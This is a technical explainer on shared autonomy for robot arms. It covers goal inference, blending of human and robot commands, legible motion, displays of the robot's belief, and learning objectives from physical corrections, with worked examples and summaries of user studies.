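The number β expresses how efficiently the robot assumes people steer. Suppose the gripper is midway between part A on the left and part B on the right, and the robot assigns A a probability of 80%. The worker then steers right, moving the gripper 5 cm closer to B and 5 cm further from A. With β = 0.2 per centimetre, this input is 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants B, so the probability of A falls to 35%. With β = 0.05, it is only 1.6 times as likely, and the probability of A falls to 71%. The worker would have to steer right three times before B became more likely than A. A robot that expects clumsy steering is therefore slow to revise its expectation when someone steers carefully.

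The robot should also infer the person's goal only from their inputs, and ignore where the arm has gone. Otherwise it treats its own help as evidence of what the person wants, and becomes increasingly confident in whichever goal it already rated as likely. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes this feedback loop. Its method assumes that the person has one fixed goal and steers as if the robot weren't helping. Both assumptions can fail at the bench. A worker who changes their mind after ten inputs towards goal A has to cancel out all ten before the robot favours goal B, and a worker who feels the arm helping may stop steering.

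### Blending the two commands

The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_person + α · u_robot

The robot's share, α, is between 0 and 1. Designers can keep it constant or let it increase with the robot's confidence in its best guess.

Suppose B is to the right (+1), A is to the left (−1), and the robot's share is 0.6. The worker pushes the joystick all the way towards B, but the robot's belief favours A. The combined command is

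0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

so the arm moves left, away from where the worker is steering it, at a fifth of its full speed. The worker can't push the joystick any further. If they can't see the robot's belief, they may reasonably conclude that the joystick is faulty, or that the arm is avoiding an obstacle. If a screen showed "left part, 80%", they would know that the robot had misunderstood them and that they should keep steering right until the belief changed.

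A share of 0.6 is realistic. With the settings used in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot's share is 0.4 when it is unsure and rises to 0.8 when it is certain and close to the goal it has inferred. Close to that goal, a belief of 80% gives a share of 0.6. At 70%, the arm stands still if the worker pushes the joystick fully the other way, because the two commands cancel out. Above 70%, the arm keeps moving towards the robot's choice however far the worker pushes against it.

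Letting go would make things worse, because under the same rule the robot takes full control when the person's input drops to almost nothing. This suits someone who has seen that the robot inferred their goal correctly. But a worker who lets go because the arm is moving the wrong way sends it to the wrong part at full speed.

Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If the worker steers left around a vice and the robot steers right, the averaged command drives the robot straight into it. Javdani and colleagues credit this objection to Trautman, who noted that blending never evaluates the motion the robot will make.

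### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident may give no help for most of the job. Javdani and colleagues had people use a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food on a plate. A blending system helped for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start. The hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning.

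The robot didn't need to know which bite the person wanted in order to turn the fork. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had built a method on this idea in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. They treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the situation and look for the action with the lowest expected cost. The exact solution takes too much computation, so they approximate it:

a* = argmin_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

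Q_g is the total cost the robot would incur by taking action a now and then acting as well as possible, if it knew the goal was g. The robot averages this cost over the goals, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and picks the action with the lowest average.

In the layout from the legible motion example, the gripper is at (0, 0), part A at (−1, 4) and part B at (1, 4). Suppose the robot minimizes the expected remaining distance. A step of one unit straight ahead leaves the gripper 3.16 units from both parts, while a step directly towards A leaves it 3.12 from A and 3.27 from B. If both parts are equally likely, the step straight ahead is better, because the step towards A leaves an average of 3.20. If A has a probability of 90%, the step towards A is slightly better. Once the gripper is at (0, 4), between the parts, moving towards one part takes it equally far away from the other,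 so the robot has to wait for the person.

The approximation is called "hindsight optimisation" because it assumes the goal will become known at the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to gather information, for example by going to a spot where the worker's next input would reveal a lot about the goal. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable because people keep steering and probably don't want a robot that treats them as a source of answers. In their experiments, the robot also planned as if the person would stop steering and leave it to finish the job.

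Their robot adds its own velocity to the person's instead of averaging the two. Far from the parts, it moves towards each one in proportion to the probability it assigns to that part. With A at 80% and B at 20%, its contribution might be −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. If the worker steered at +1, the arm would move right at 0.4. This robot has the same wrong belief as the blending robot but doesn't overrule the worker. But this depends on the speeds the designer chooses, and with twice as much assistance the arm would again move left.

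In the feeding study, which had 22 usable participants, people got their bite faster and more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or direct control. Eight never had to switch joystick modes. But when the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place as people tried to adjust it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect this and help less.

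They also tried the method on a job where the person and the robot had different goals. People tied ribbons around four boxes while HERB, the two-armed robot, stamped them, and they couldn't work on the same box at the same time. HERB moved towards boxes that the person seemed unlikely to want next, and kept reconsidering its choice. People spent less time waiting, and less time with a hand within 8 cm of the robot's, than when HERB predicted the person's box only once and then committed to a box of its own. The results for total time were mixed, but at a bench, keeping hands further apart may matter more than finishing sooner.

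### Showing the belief through the help itself

Legible motion can also show which goal the robot has inferred from the person's input. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a study from June 2026, the robot scores each possible next step by how clearly it points to the inferred goal rather than the most similar alternative. The robot multiplies this score by a weight λ and adds it to a score for progress. With λ = 0, the robot takes the efficient route, which the study calls standard shared autonomy.

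In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot across a screen towards one of two targets that were close together and in nearly the same direction. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the program paused and asked them whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

| Measure | Standard (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
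| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

People who saw the standard version were barely better than chance at naming the target. With legible motion, people were almost always right and used the controller much less. The high setting brought no significant gain over the medium one on any of these measures. Some people found the high setting too assertive, which may be why the collaboration rating didn't rise further.

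In the physical study, which used a real arm and two neighbouring boxes, each of the 15 people made five reaches with standard assistance and five with legible assistance, in random order.

| Measure | Standard | Legible |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 5.28 | 8.17 |
| Average joystick input | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Time per reach | 9.9 s | 11.1 s |

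All four differences were significant. The 27% drop in average input somewhat overstates the saving, because each legible reach took 12% longer. Multiplying average input by time suggests that total input fell by about 18%. For safety reasons, the researchers didn't pause the real arm to ask people what it had inferred, so the direct evidence that people could read its belief comes only from the simulation.

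The study doesn't cover the case in which the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should help at first, because the worker would see the arm veer towards A. But the robot's share of control also increases with its confidence, so the mistake would be easier to see but harder to overrule, as the paper acknowledges. The study also doesn't show whether the method works in a cluttered scene.

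### Showing the belief on a screen or by voice

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared ways of showing the robot's belief without changing how it inferred goals or blended commands. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm to put groceries on shelves, and then to sort recycling from a more cluttered table. They did each task by direct control, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance plus each of four kinds of feedback. A tablet showed either a box around the robot's best guess or boxes around every candidate, with percentages. Headphones played either the name of the new target whenever the robot's guess changed or the percentages of every candidate above 40%.

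With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess was right more of the time and changed less often, with no significant differences between the four. The software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the people, who presumably steered more clearly when they could see or hear that the robot had guessed the wrong object. Showing people the robot's guess can therefore make the guess more accurate.

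Belsare and colleagues count changes in the robot's guess as "corrective inputs". This measure is loose because the guess can also change when a person's hand wobbles, and a big correction counts the same as a small one.

Trust followed a different pattern. Compared with silent assistance, only the single box on the tablet raised it significantly, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Preferences also depended on the task. With the groceries, 52% preferred the tablet with all the percentages and 24% preferred the single box. With the recycling, 48% preferred the single box and 16% preferred the percentages. One participant said they "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while sorting.

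Hardly anyone chose the spoken percentages, but a few people preferred the brief spoken updates because they could keep their eyes on the objects. This could matter more at the repair bench than in the study, where people saw the scene on a screen anyway. A worker looking into a pump casing can hear "right part" without looking up.

Other researchers have shown people the help a robot plans to give, as well as the goal it has inferred. Belsare and colleagues describe work by Brooks and Szafir, who displayed an arm's intended goals and paths to make people more willing to accept its assistance. Zolotas and Demiris used headsets to show people what a robotic wheelchair's shared controller was doing. A wheelchair's planned path may be more useful to see than its goal, because a driver who knows the chair is heading for the right door still needs to know why it is turning away from the door frame.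 Mullen and colleagues compared a headset with signals that people could feel. Each project tested its display as part of one system, so they don't show which kind of display is best.

Robots that people touch can also convey information through force, as when a worker feels the arm resist. Selvaggio and colleagues warn that if the robot has misjudged the goal, these forces can conflict with what people see or hear, and that this conflict can lower trust.

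### Following the person or bringing them round

Most of these methods treat the person's choice of goal as correct, though the worker may be steering towards a part that is too heavy for the gripper or choosing a grasp that will slip. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) let the robot decide whether to follow the person or try to change their mind.

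The robot estimates the person's goal and their adaptability, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot move toward it. The estimate of adaptability goes down if the person keeps steering against the robot and up if they go along with it. The model assumes that people react only to the robot's most recent actions.

In a test with two bottles on a table, the robot received 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step in which it clearly went against the person. Three steps of disagreement lose the robot 0.96 points, slightly less than the 1 extra point for the better bottle. Four steps lose it 1.28, so the robot scores higher by giving in. Without this penalty, the robot would always ignore the joystick, because only the robot moves the arm in this setup. A penalty is less important when two partners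 carry a table, since the table doesn't move if they push against each other equally hard.

The researchers divided 51 people into three groups and asked each person which bottle they wanted first. They then designated the other bottle as the "better" one. One robot always went to the better bottle, another always followed the person, and the third adapted. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 9 went for the better bottle in the last of three trials. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always followed them changed their choice at any point. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them, and there was no significant difference in trust between the adaptive robot and the one that always followed. With groups this small, the test could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

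The result is encouraging but also a little worrying, because the extra point existed only in the robot's software and people changed their minds without seeing any reason to prefer the other bottle. They would presumably have done the same if the robot had been wrong. The method assumes that the robot can identify the better goal, and at a bench it often can't. If workers can see that the arm is steering away from a part because the part is too heavy, they can check whether that is true instead of having to guess why the arm is pulling the other way.

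### Setting the robot's share by the person's skill

Some robots adjust how much control they take to how well the person is doing. Selvaggio and colleagues describe surgical systems that restrict skilled operators less, and training systems that give trainees less help as they improve. Another system infers how skilled someone is at driving a mobile robot remotely and bases its assistance on that.

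Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Model of Robot Trust in Human Co-worker for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, call such an estimate the robot's "trust" in the person. This stretches the word, since trust is otherwise a person's attitude. Their score is a running average of performance:

T[n] = Σ_k γ^k p[n−k] / Σ_k γ^k

Here p is the person's performance at each moment, from 0 to 1, and γ makes older performance count for less. If γ is 0.5 and the last three values of p are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.46, compared with a plain average of 0.6.

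Performance includes how smoothly the person moves the arm, how tired they are likely to be from pushing it, and their estimated mental workload. The model multiplies all of this by two safety scores, so performance is zero if either score is zero. One score depends on how hard the arm would have to brake to avoid hitting something, and the other on how close the arm is to a posture in which its joints would have to move very fast. Wang and colleagues tested the model with one person, who moved an arm along a path shown on a monitor, so it is hard to know how well the model would rate anyone else.

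Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) argue in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* that, for safety, a robot needs some estimate of how far it can trust the worker. If a worker puts a car battery down the wrong way round, a robot that assumes the worker is always right may drive its screwdriver into the battery's modules. They propose that the robot slow down or use less force when it has reason to doubt the person. It might also become more careful when the person seems to trust it too much. The paper reports no experiment.

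A robot that gives itself more control when the person seems unskilled can make a disagreement worse. Suppose the worker steers towards B while the arm pulls towards A. Fighting the arm makes the worker's movements jerky and tiring, which would probably lower a score like Wang and colleagues'. If the robot then increases its share from 0.6 to 0.7, the combined command goes from −0.2 to −0.4, and the arm moves the wrong way twice as fast. Before a robot treats rough steering as a lack of skill, it should check whether the steering is rough only when the two disagree.

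### Seeing the help without controlling it

Showing people the robot's belief doesn't give them more say in what it does. In the example with B and A, the screen may show "left part, 80%", but the arm keeps moving left at the same speed until the belief changes. The worker now knows that the robot is overruling them, and may feel less in control than when they suspected a faulty joystick.

There is good evidence that assistance can reduce people's sense of control. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding study, people felt less in control with each step from direct control to blending, then to hindsight optimisation, then to full autonomy. In a smaller study, ten people picked up objects faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending, but felt less in control and tended to prefer blending. One of them didn't like the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". None of these robots displayed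 its belief, so the studies show the effect of assistance, not of making the belief visible. The complaints about overly assertive motion in *Legible Shared Autonomy* are more relevant to showing a belief, but only some participants made them, and only about the highest setting.

People may give up some control for help that is worth having. In the feeding study, where steering was hard, people liked hindsight optimisation more than blending even though they felt less in control. But they also tended to rank direct control above both blending and full autonomy, and one person complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". In a study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Javdani and colleagues, users preferred more control when giving it up didn't save them time.

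Getting used to the robot may also help. One person in the object study disliked hindsight optimisation at first but started to prefer it after learning how it behaved. A display of the robot's belief might speed this up, but the study didn't test one.

The most convincing reply is to let the person act on what they see. If the robot reduced its share from 0.6 to 0.3 whenever the worker kept steering against it, the combined command would go from −0.2 to +0.4, and the arm would move towards B before the robot's belief had changed to match. The worker could then see from the display that it was worth insisting. The robot should yield only up to a limit, since one that always gives in can't protect anyone from a bad grasp. Selvaggio and colleagues doubt that there is one right level of autonomy and expect that designers will have to choose it case by case.

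### How much testing lies behind this

Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy, published from 2020 to 2024 in two leading robotics journals and at one conference. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers ran no user study or only tried the system themselves. The rest had a median of 10 participants. When ten people each try both versions of a robot, the study can reliably detect an average benefit only if it is at least about as large as the typical variation in benefit between people. Some studies are small for a good reason, such as needing surgeons as participants.

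By this standard, the studies of legible motion and of belief displays were fairly large. But most experiments in the review lasted less than an hour, and the effects of sharing control may differ after months. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner gradually stops asking for tea. The robot's belief about what the owner wants would become more accurate, but only because the owner had given up on tea. The field also has few standard tasks or measures, so arbitration rules are hard to compare.

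Only 10 of the 195 papers were mainly about human-robot collaboration, compared with 49 on assistive robots and 46 on general object handling. Many of the results come from people using a joystick at some distance from the arm. A worker with a hand on the arm gets extra information from its resistance but has less time to react when it moves the wrong way.

Generative models, which learn to produce actions, text or images from many examples, are starting to change how robots share control. Some early systems learned to turn a simple joystick movement into a complex motion of the whole arm. Newer ones treat the person's command as a noisy version of a good action and remove the noise, so a learned rule replaces the weighted average. Others let people steer a trained policy while it runs, with a sketch, a spoken instruction or a small push. The main review included only three papers involving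 language models, all from 2024.

These systems can cope with goals that nobody listed but, like other learned policies, they may have no explicit belief over goals to display. Researchers have tried to measure a policy's uncertainty in other ways, such as checking how much its possible actions differ, and to use this to decide when the robot should ask for help. From such a measure, the worker could learn that the arm is unsure, but not which part it is about to reach for. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead show short generated videos of the ways it might proceed and let the person choose. For this to work, the arm would have to do what the chosen video shows.

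## Correcting a robot whose expectations are wrong

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that shared control lets a person correct a robot's motion for the moment but doesn't change its long-term behaviour. A worker can steer a robot arm to the right part this time, but the arm may still head for the wrong one tomorrow. A momentary correction is often enough, for instance when someone has left a mug in the arm's way. But if the arm carries every part too high, the worker has to change the objective it plans with, or they will have to push it down each time.

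### After the worker lets go

Suppose the arm is carrying a ceramic bearing across the bench, and the worker pushes the arm down because the bearing would crack if it fell from that height. The arm's response depends on its controller.

| Controller | Rest of this trip | Later trips |
|---|---|---|
| Impedance control | Springs back to the high path | High |
| Bends its path to fit the push | Lower around the place where the worker pushed | High again once the arm plans a new path |
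| Learns from the push | Low all the way | Low, if the arm keeps what it learned |

In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a person pushing a robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. They compared a robot that learned from the pushes with one that only bent its path in response. After four pushes, the learning robot kept the cup away from the laptop by itself. The other robot changed its path a little with each push, so the person had to push more often and use more effort.

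### A push as evidence

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. A push is then evidence about the objective the robot should have had. Their robot responds in four steps:

1. It estimates the path the person wants by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the points near the push move with it, as they would on an elastic band.
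2. It adds up each feature, such as height above the table, along both paths.
3. It changes the weight of each feature according to the difference between the two totals.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

If the weights are costs, the third step is

θ_new = θ − α · (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

Here θ is a feature's weight, Φ is the feature's total along a path, and α is the step size.

Suppose the arm measures its height in decimetres at six points. The planned path has heights of 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, which add up to 5. The push bends it to 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 3. The weight on height was 0, so the arm had ignored height altogether. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

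0 − 0.1 × (3 − 5) = 0.2

Suppose the arm must next choose between the planned route, which takes 3 seconds, and a lower one with a total height of 2, which takes 3.4 seconds. Each second adds 1 penalty point, and the arm picks the route with the fewest points. Before the correction, it would have picked the planned route, with 3 points against 3.4. With the new weight on height, the planned route gets 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 points and the lower one gets 3.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8, so the arm takes the lower route, even though the worker never showed it that route. The arm will also stay low over other benches, because it has learned a preference rather than a specific path.

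With a step size of 0.05, the weight would rise only to 0.1. The robot would still choose the high route, which would have the lower score (3.5 against 3.6), and the worker would have to push again. With a larger step, the worker needs fewer pushes, but an accidental knock changes the weights more. In the derivation, the step size represents how far the robot lets a push move its weights from their starting values.

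Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule by simplifying a harder problem, in which the robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and plan with all of them. That computation takes too long while someone is pushing the robot. Their robot keeps only its best estimate, which makes it fast but means it has no measure of its uncertainty to show people.

### Less pushing, but no more predictable

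Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm that carried a cup. In separate tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high, or took it over a laptop. Each person corrected the arm both when it learned from their pushes and when it used impedance control, which made it spring back after a push.

People spent less time pushing the learning arm and used less force. They also rated it higher for understanding what they wanted (5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7) and for collaboration (4.8 compared with 1.8). The test favoured learning, because the researchers had given the arm the one feature each task required and had shown people the path to aim for.

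The learning arm was no easier to predict, however. People rated their ability to anticipate its response to a correction at 4.7, compared with 4.9 for the impedance arm, and the difference was not significant. One person said that if they pushed hard enough, the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The person pushes and sees the arm take a different path, but has to guess what it inferred from the push.

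After each push, the arm plans a complete path from the original start instead of from wherever the person is holding it. If it planned from the held position, that position would always be on the path, so the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell by touch where the arm planned to go or whether it needed another push.

### Learning more than the person meant

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints in exactly one direction. A worker who presses the gripper down may also tilt it, and the update rule would treat the tilt as a correction too. The worker then has to fix the robot's expectation about tilt, which was right before the push.

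Losey and colleagues address this by changing only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. If a push lowers the height total by 2 and raises the tilt total by 0.5, with both on the same scale, the robot updates the weight for height and leaves the weight for tilt alone. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of moments at which the person had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56.

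Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. With the one-feature rule, the arm made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo earlier corrections. When height and tilt both needed correcting, the arm also ended up with better weights. When only height was wrong, the rule protected the tilt but left the height less accurate than the ordinary rule did, perhaps because some pushes meant for height changed tilt more, so the arm learned nothing about height from them. The amount people pushed didn't differ significantly between the two versions. The one-feature rule seems useful mainly when a job has several things to get right, as most repair-bench jobs do.

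### The wet patch

The robot can make a worse mistake when none of its features represents the person's reason for the correction. Suppose coolant has leaked onto the bench, and the worker steers the arm around the wet patch to keep the bearing dry. This path goes under a lamp, so the worker also pushes the arm down a little, and the height total again falls from 5 to 3.

The arm has a feature for height but none for wetness, so it repeats its earlier calculation, raises the weight on height to 0.2, and carries the next bearing low over the bench. It may well go straight across the coolant, closer to it than before. This would baffle the worker, who has just shown it how to go around the coolant.

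Keeping a probability for every set of weights wouldn't prevent this, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out. Such a robot asks which of its hypotheses is right, but never whether any of them is. They have the robot estimate how well its features explain the push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

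Here u is the push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is a weight on effort. If the person used much more force than the feature change required, β is low, which suggests that they wanted something else.

For simplicity, suppose that only a downward push changes the height. The worker pushes with 10 newtons sideways and 3 down to move the arm around the wet patch. A push of 3 newtons straight down would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in the formula is 109 − 9 = 100. Someone who only wanted the arm lower might push with 3 newtons down and accidentally add 1 newton sideways. The difference would then be 10 − 9 = 1, so their β would be 100 times as high.

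The robot converts β into a probability, p, that its features explain the push, using pushes recorded from people whose aims the researchers knew. It then scales the update:

θ_new = θ − α · p · (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

When p is 90%, the weight on height rises to 0.18 and the arm takes the low route, but when p is 10%, the weight rises only to 0.02 and the arm moves much as it did before.

Twelve people tested this by correcting an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the arm had no feature for the problem, the cautious version ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that always made the full update. In the other half, there was no significant difference, so the caution seems to have done little harm. People noticed less unwanted learning with the cautious arm, but they didn't find it significantly better at completing the task. This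 makes sense, because a cautious arm avoids learning the wrong lesson about height but still learns nothing about coolant.

The method can fail to detect a missing feature when that feature happens to coincide with a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, and from one such path it concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. At the bench, if the only way past a hanging hose is straight underneath, the robot can't tell whether the worker is pushing the arm to avoid the hose or because they want a lower path. More examples help because one wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all. A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy, and the method can't distinguish this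 from a missing feature.

### Teaching the robot what it is missing

A robot that can detect a push it can't explain can ask the person about it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot uses β to estimate how well the features it knows explain a push. If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature instead of updating its weights.

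*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) introduced a way to teach a robot a feature. The person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is absent. For the coolant, the worker would guide the gripper from the wet patch to a dry part of the bench, then repeat this from other starting points. A neural network learns to give each position a number that falls along each of these "feature traces". Training compares each pair of points on a trace. If the network scores a point over the patch at 2 and a point beyond it at 0, the probability it assigns to the first being wetter is e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%, and training pushes this towards 100%.

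This takes less data than asking for complete demonstrations and leaving the robot to work out what they have in common. But in one comparison, the simulated teacher gave ten traces for each missing feature, which is a lot to ask of someone in the middle of a repair. The network also needs an input related to coolant. If it gets only positions, it will learn to avoid that part of the bench, even after someone has wiped it dry.

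The comparison comes from *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), which proposed the method that did better than feature traces whenever a feature was missing. The experiment used a real robot arm, but a program that knew the correct objective did the teaching, so it is unclear how the methods would rank with people, whose pushes are less precise.

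*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the person corrects the robot by moving an object instead of changing the robot's motion. For example, a worker could pull a dripping pump out from under the arm's path, though they couldn't slide a wet patch along the bench. Because nothing else has changed, only the moved object can explain the correction. This removes much of the ambiguity of a push, which can change height, tilt and distance at once.

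### When people step in

These methods also assume that people correct a robot when it is about to make a mistake, that they judge this accurately, and that they put in effort only to get a better result. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people, who watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and corrected it by hand.

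Each person supervised 64 placements. For half of the people, the arm was competent and would have got 75% right if left alone, and for the other half it would have got 25% right. When it was going to fail, it headed either for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot on the bench near the right hole. Within each half, the arm's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, which made six groups of ten people. The researchers told people that the arm was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script.

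They expected people to trust the competent arm and so to correct it late and miss some of its mistakes. The opposite happened.

| Measure | Competent arm | Incompetent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people interrupted | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Time until correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Time until correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
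| Share of path left at correction, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |
| Share of path left at correction, legible motion | 16% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness might also explain some of the difference, since people stood beside the incompetent arm for up to an hour and it needed 48 corrections, compared with 16 for the competent one. However, people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as an explanation.

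Legible motion didn't significantly improve people's judgement of whether the arm would fail, and there was no evidence that it led them to step in sooner. This is surprising, because seeing the arm's goal early should help people notice when it is wrong. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. In half of the failures, the arm also ended close to the right hole, so even a legible path would have shown the problem late.

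More effort was only weakly associated with more precise placement of the shape, and the association was weaker when the incompetent arm moved legibly than when it moved predictably. So a hard push isn't good evidence that the person was being careful.

A robot might also learn from the motions that people don't correct. Based on the rates in the study's table, about 1% of the competent arm's uncorrected placements would have been failures, compared with about 26% of the incompetent arm's. The paper instead reports 7.1% and 4.1%, which are hard to reconcile with its other results, and advises designers to be more wary of silence when the robot is competent. If the rates in the table are right, a robot should be most careful about treating silence as approval when it is incompetent.

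The paper also suggests that a competent robot could occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose so that people interrupt it less. This seems unwise at a bench, because people who make fewer needless corrections could also miss more necessary ones, and some of those misses would put fingers at risk.

### How good the corrections are

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens just before a person takes over and what the person does then. Eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They watched it through two camera views and took over with a hand controller. The researchers also trained a near-perfect policy for each task and used it to estimate how far the arm was from success at every step.

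People tended to take over after the arm had stopped getting closer to success or had started to slip back, even though its latest action was hardly any worse than at other times. This finding may partly reflect the procedure, in which participants were to take over when they judged the arm unsuccessful or too slow to progress. Stalled progress is also a weak predictor of any particular takeover. A model based on it identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but people were in control in only 17.5% of the moments it picked out. A model based on bad individual actions did worse, at 45% and 11%.

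When a robot learns from corrections, the mistake may have happened some time before the worker's push. If the arm at the bench has been nudging a bearing against the rim of its seat for five seconds when the worker pushes the arm, the last nudge was no worse than the earlier ones.

The corrections did not always help. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Finishing the task after a person's corrective action would have taken about three times as many steps as after the best action, and 30% of takeovers left the arm further from success than before. People did better when they demonstrated a task from the beginning than when they took over halfway through.

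The way actions were scored may explain some of this. Each action's score depends on how fast the near-perfect policy could finish from there, so a person who grasps a can from the other side may score badly even if their plan is sound. The controller also didn't let people rotate the gripper. Someone guiding a real robot arm by hand might do better, but these results are a good reason not to copy corrections as if they came from an expert.

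Teegavarapu and colleagues' method treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for the actions a person takes during a takeover, but still has to find out by practice whether they lead to success. Learning by trial and error normally passes credit back to earlier steps, so the bonus would also reward whatever made the person step in, and the robot could learn to get stuck. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of how good each action is, one with the bonus and one without, and uses the one without to pass credit back.

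They applied this to vision-language-action models, which have no list of feature weights that a push could update. With the new method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. A standard method that partly imitates corrections never completed the task, although the person was in control for 25% of its training, compared with 18% for the new method. When the robot poured coffee beans from a test tube, the new method succeeded in seven of ten trials and the standard method in three of ten.

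### Showing what the robot has learned

People might correct a robot better if they knew what it had learned from their last correction. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Watching the robot work closes this gap slowly, because each trip shows only part of what the robot has learned. After the wet patch, the worker wouldn't find out about the new weight on height until the robot brought the next bearing over low.

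A robot's questions can show a worker what it has learned and what it is still unsure about. Suppose a robot arm shows the worker two possible paths, one high and one low, that both stay well away from the worker's hand, and asks which is better. The worker can infer that the arm has learned to avoid the hand but is unsure how high to move. Habibian and colleagues describe a method that picks questions whose options agree on what the robot knows and differ where it is uncertain. If a robot picks questions only to gather information quickly, the two paths may differ in many ways at once, and the worker learns little about which difference matters. With exoskeletons, people can feel the options. In one system, the wearer tries several ways of walking, says which they prefer, and notices from the next set how the robot is adapting.

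Robots can also ask in words. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a system that detects which features a person's demonstrations have covered poorly, names them, and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the person's objective better this way than by asking at random or accepting whatever demonstrations it got. The arm at the bench could say that it has seen few examples of how to carry a part near the lamp. But it can only name features it has, so it couldn't ask about coolant.

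Displays can directly show what the robot learned from a correction. A headset could draw the arm's next path over the bench as soon as the worker lets go. If the line ran low across the wet patch, the worker would see that the robot had misunderstood before the arm acted on it. Text such as "carry parts lower from now on" would describe the path less precisely but state the rule more clearly, and the worker could reject it with a word.

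Another option is a soft inflatable display wrapped round the arm, which can change its pressure under the worker's hand as they push. The worker doesn't have to look up or wear anything, and the signal comes during the correction. For example, the sleeve could be firm while the arm is unsure and soften as it becomes confident. But pressure can't easily show which feature the arm is unsure about, and the worker has to be holding the right part of the arm. They might also mistake a change in pressure for a change in the arm's resistance. A sleeve therefore seems best for showing when to stop teaching, and a picture or sentence for showing what the arm has learned.

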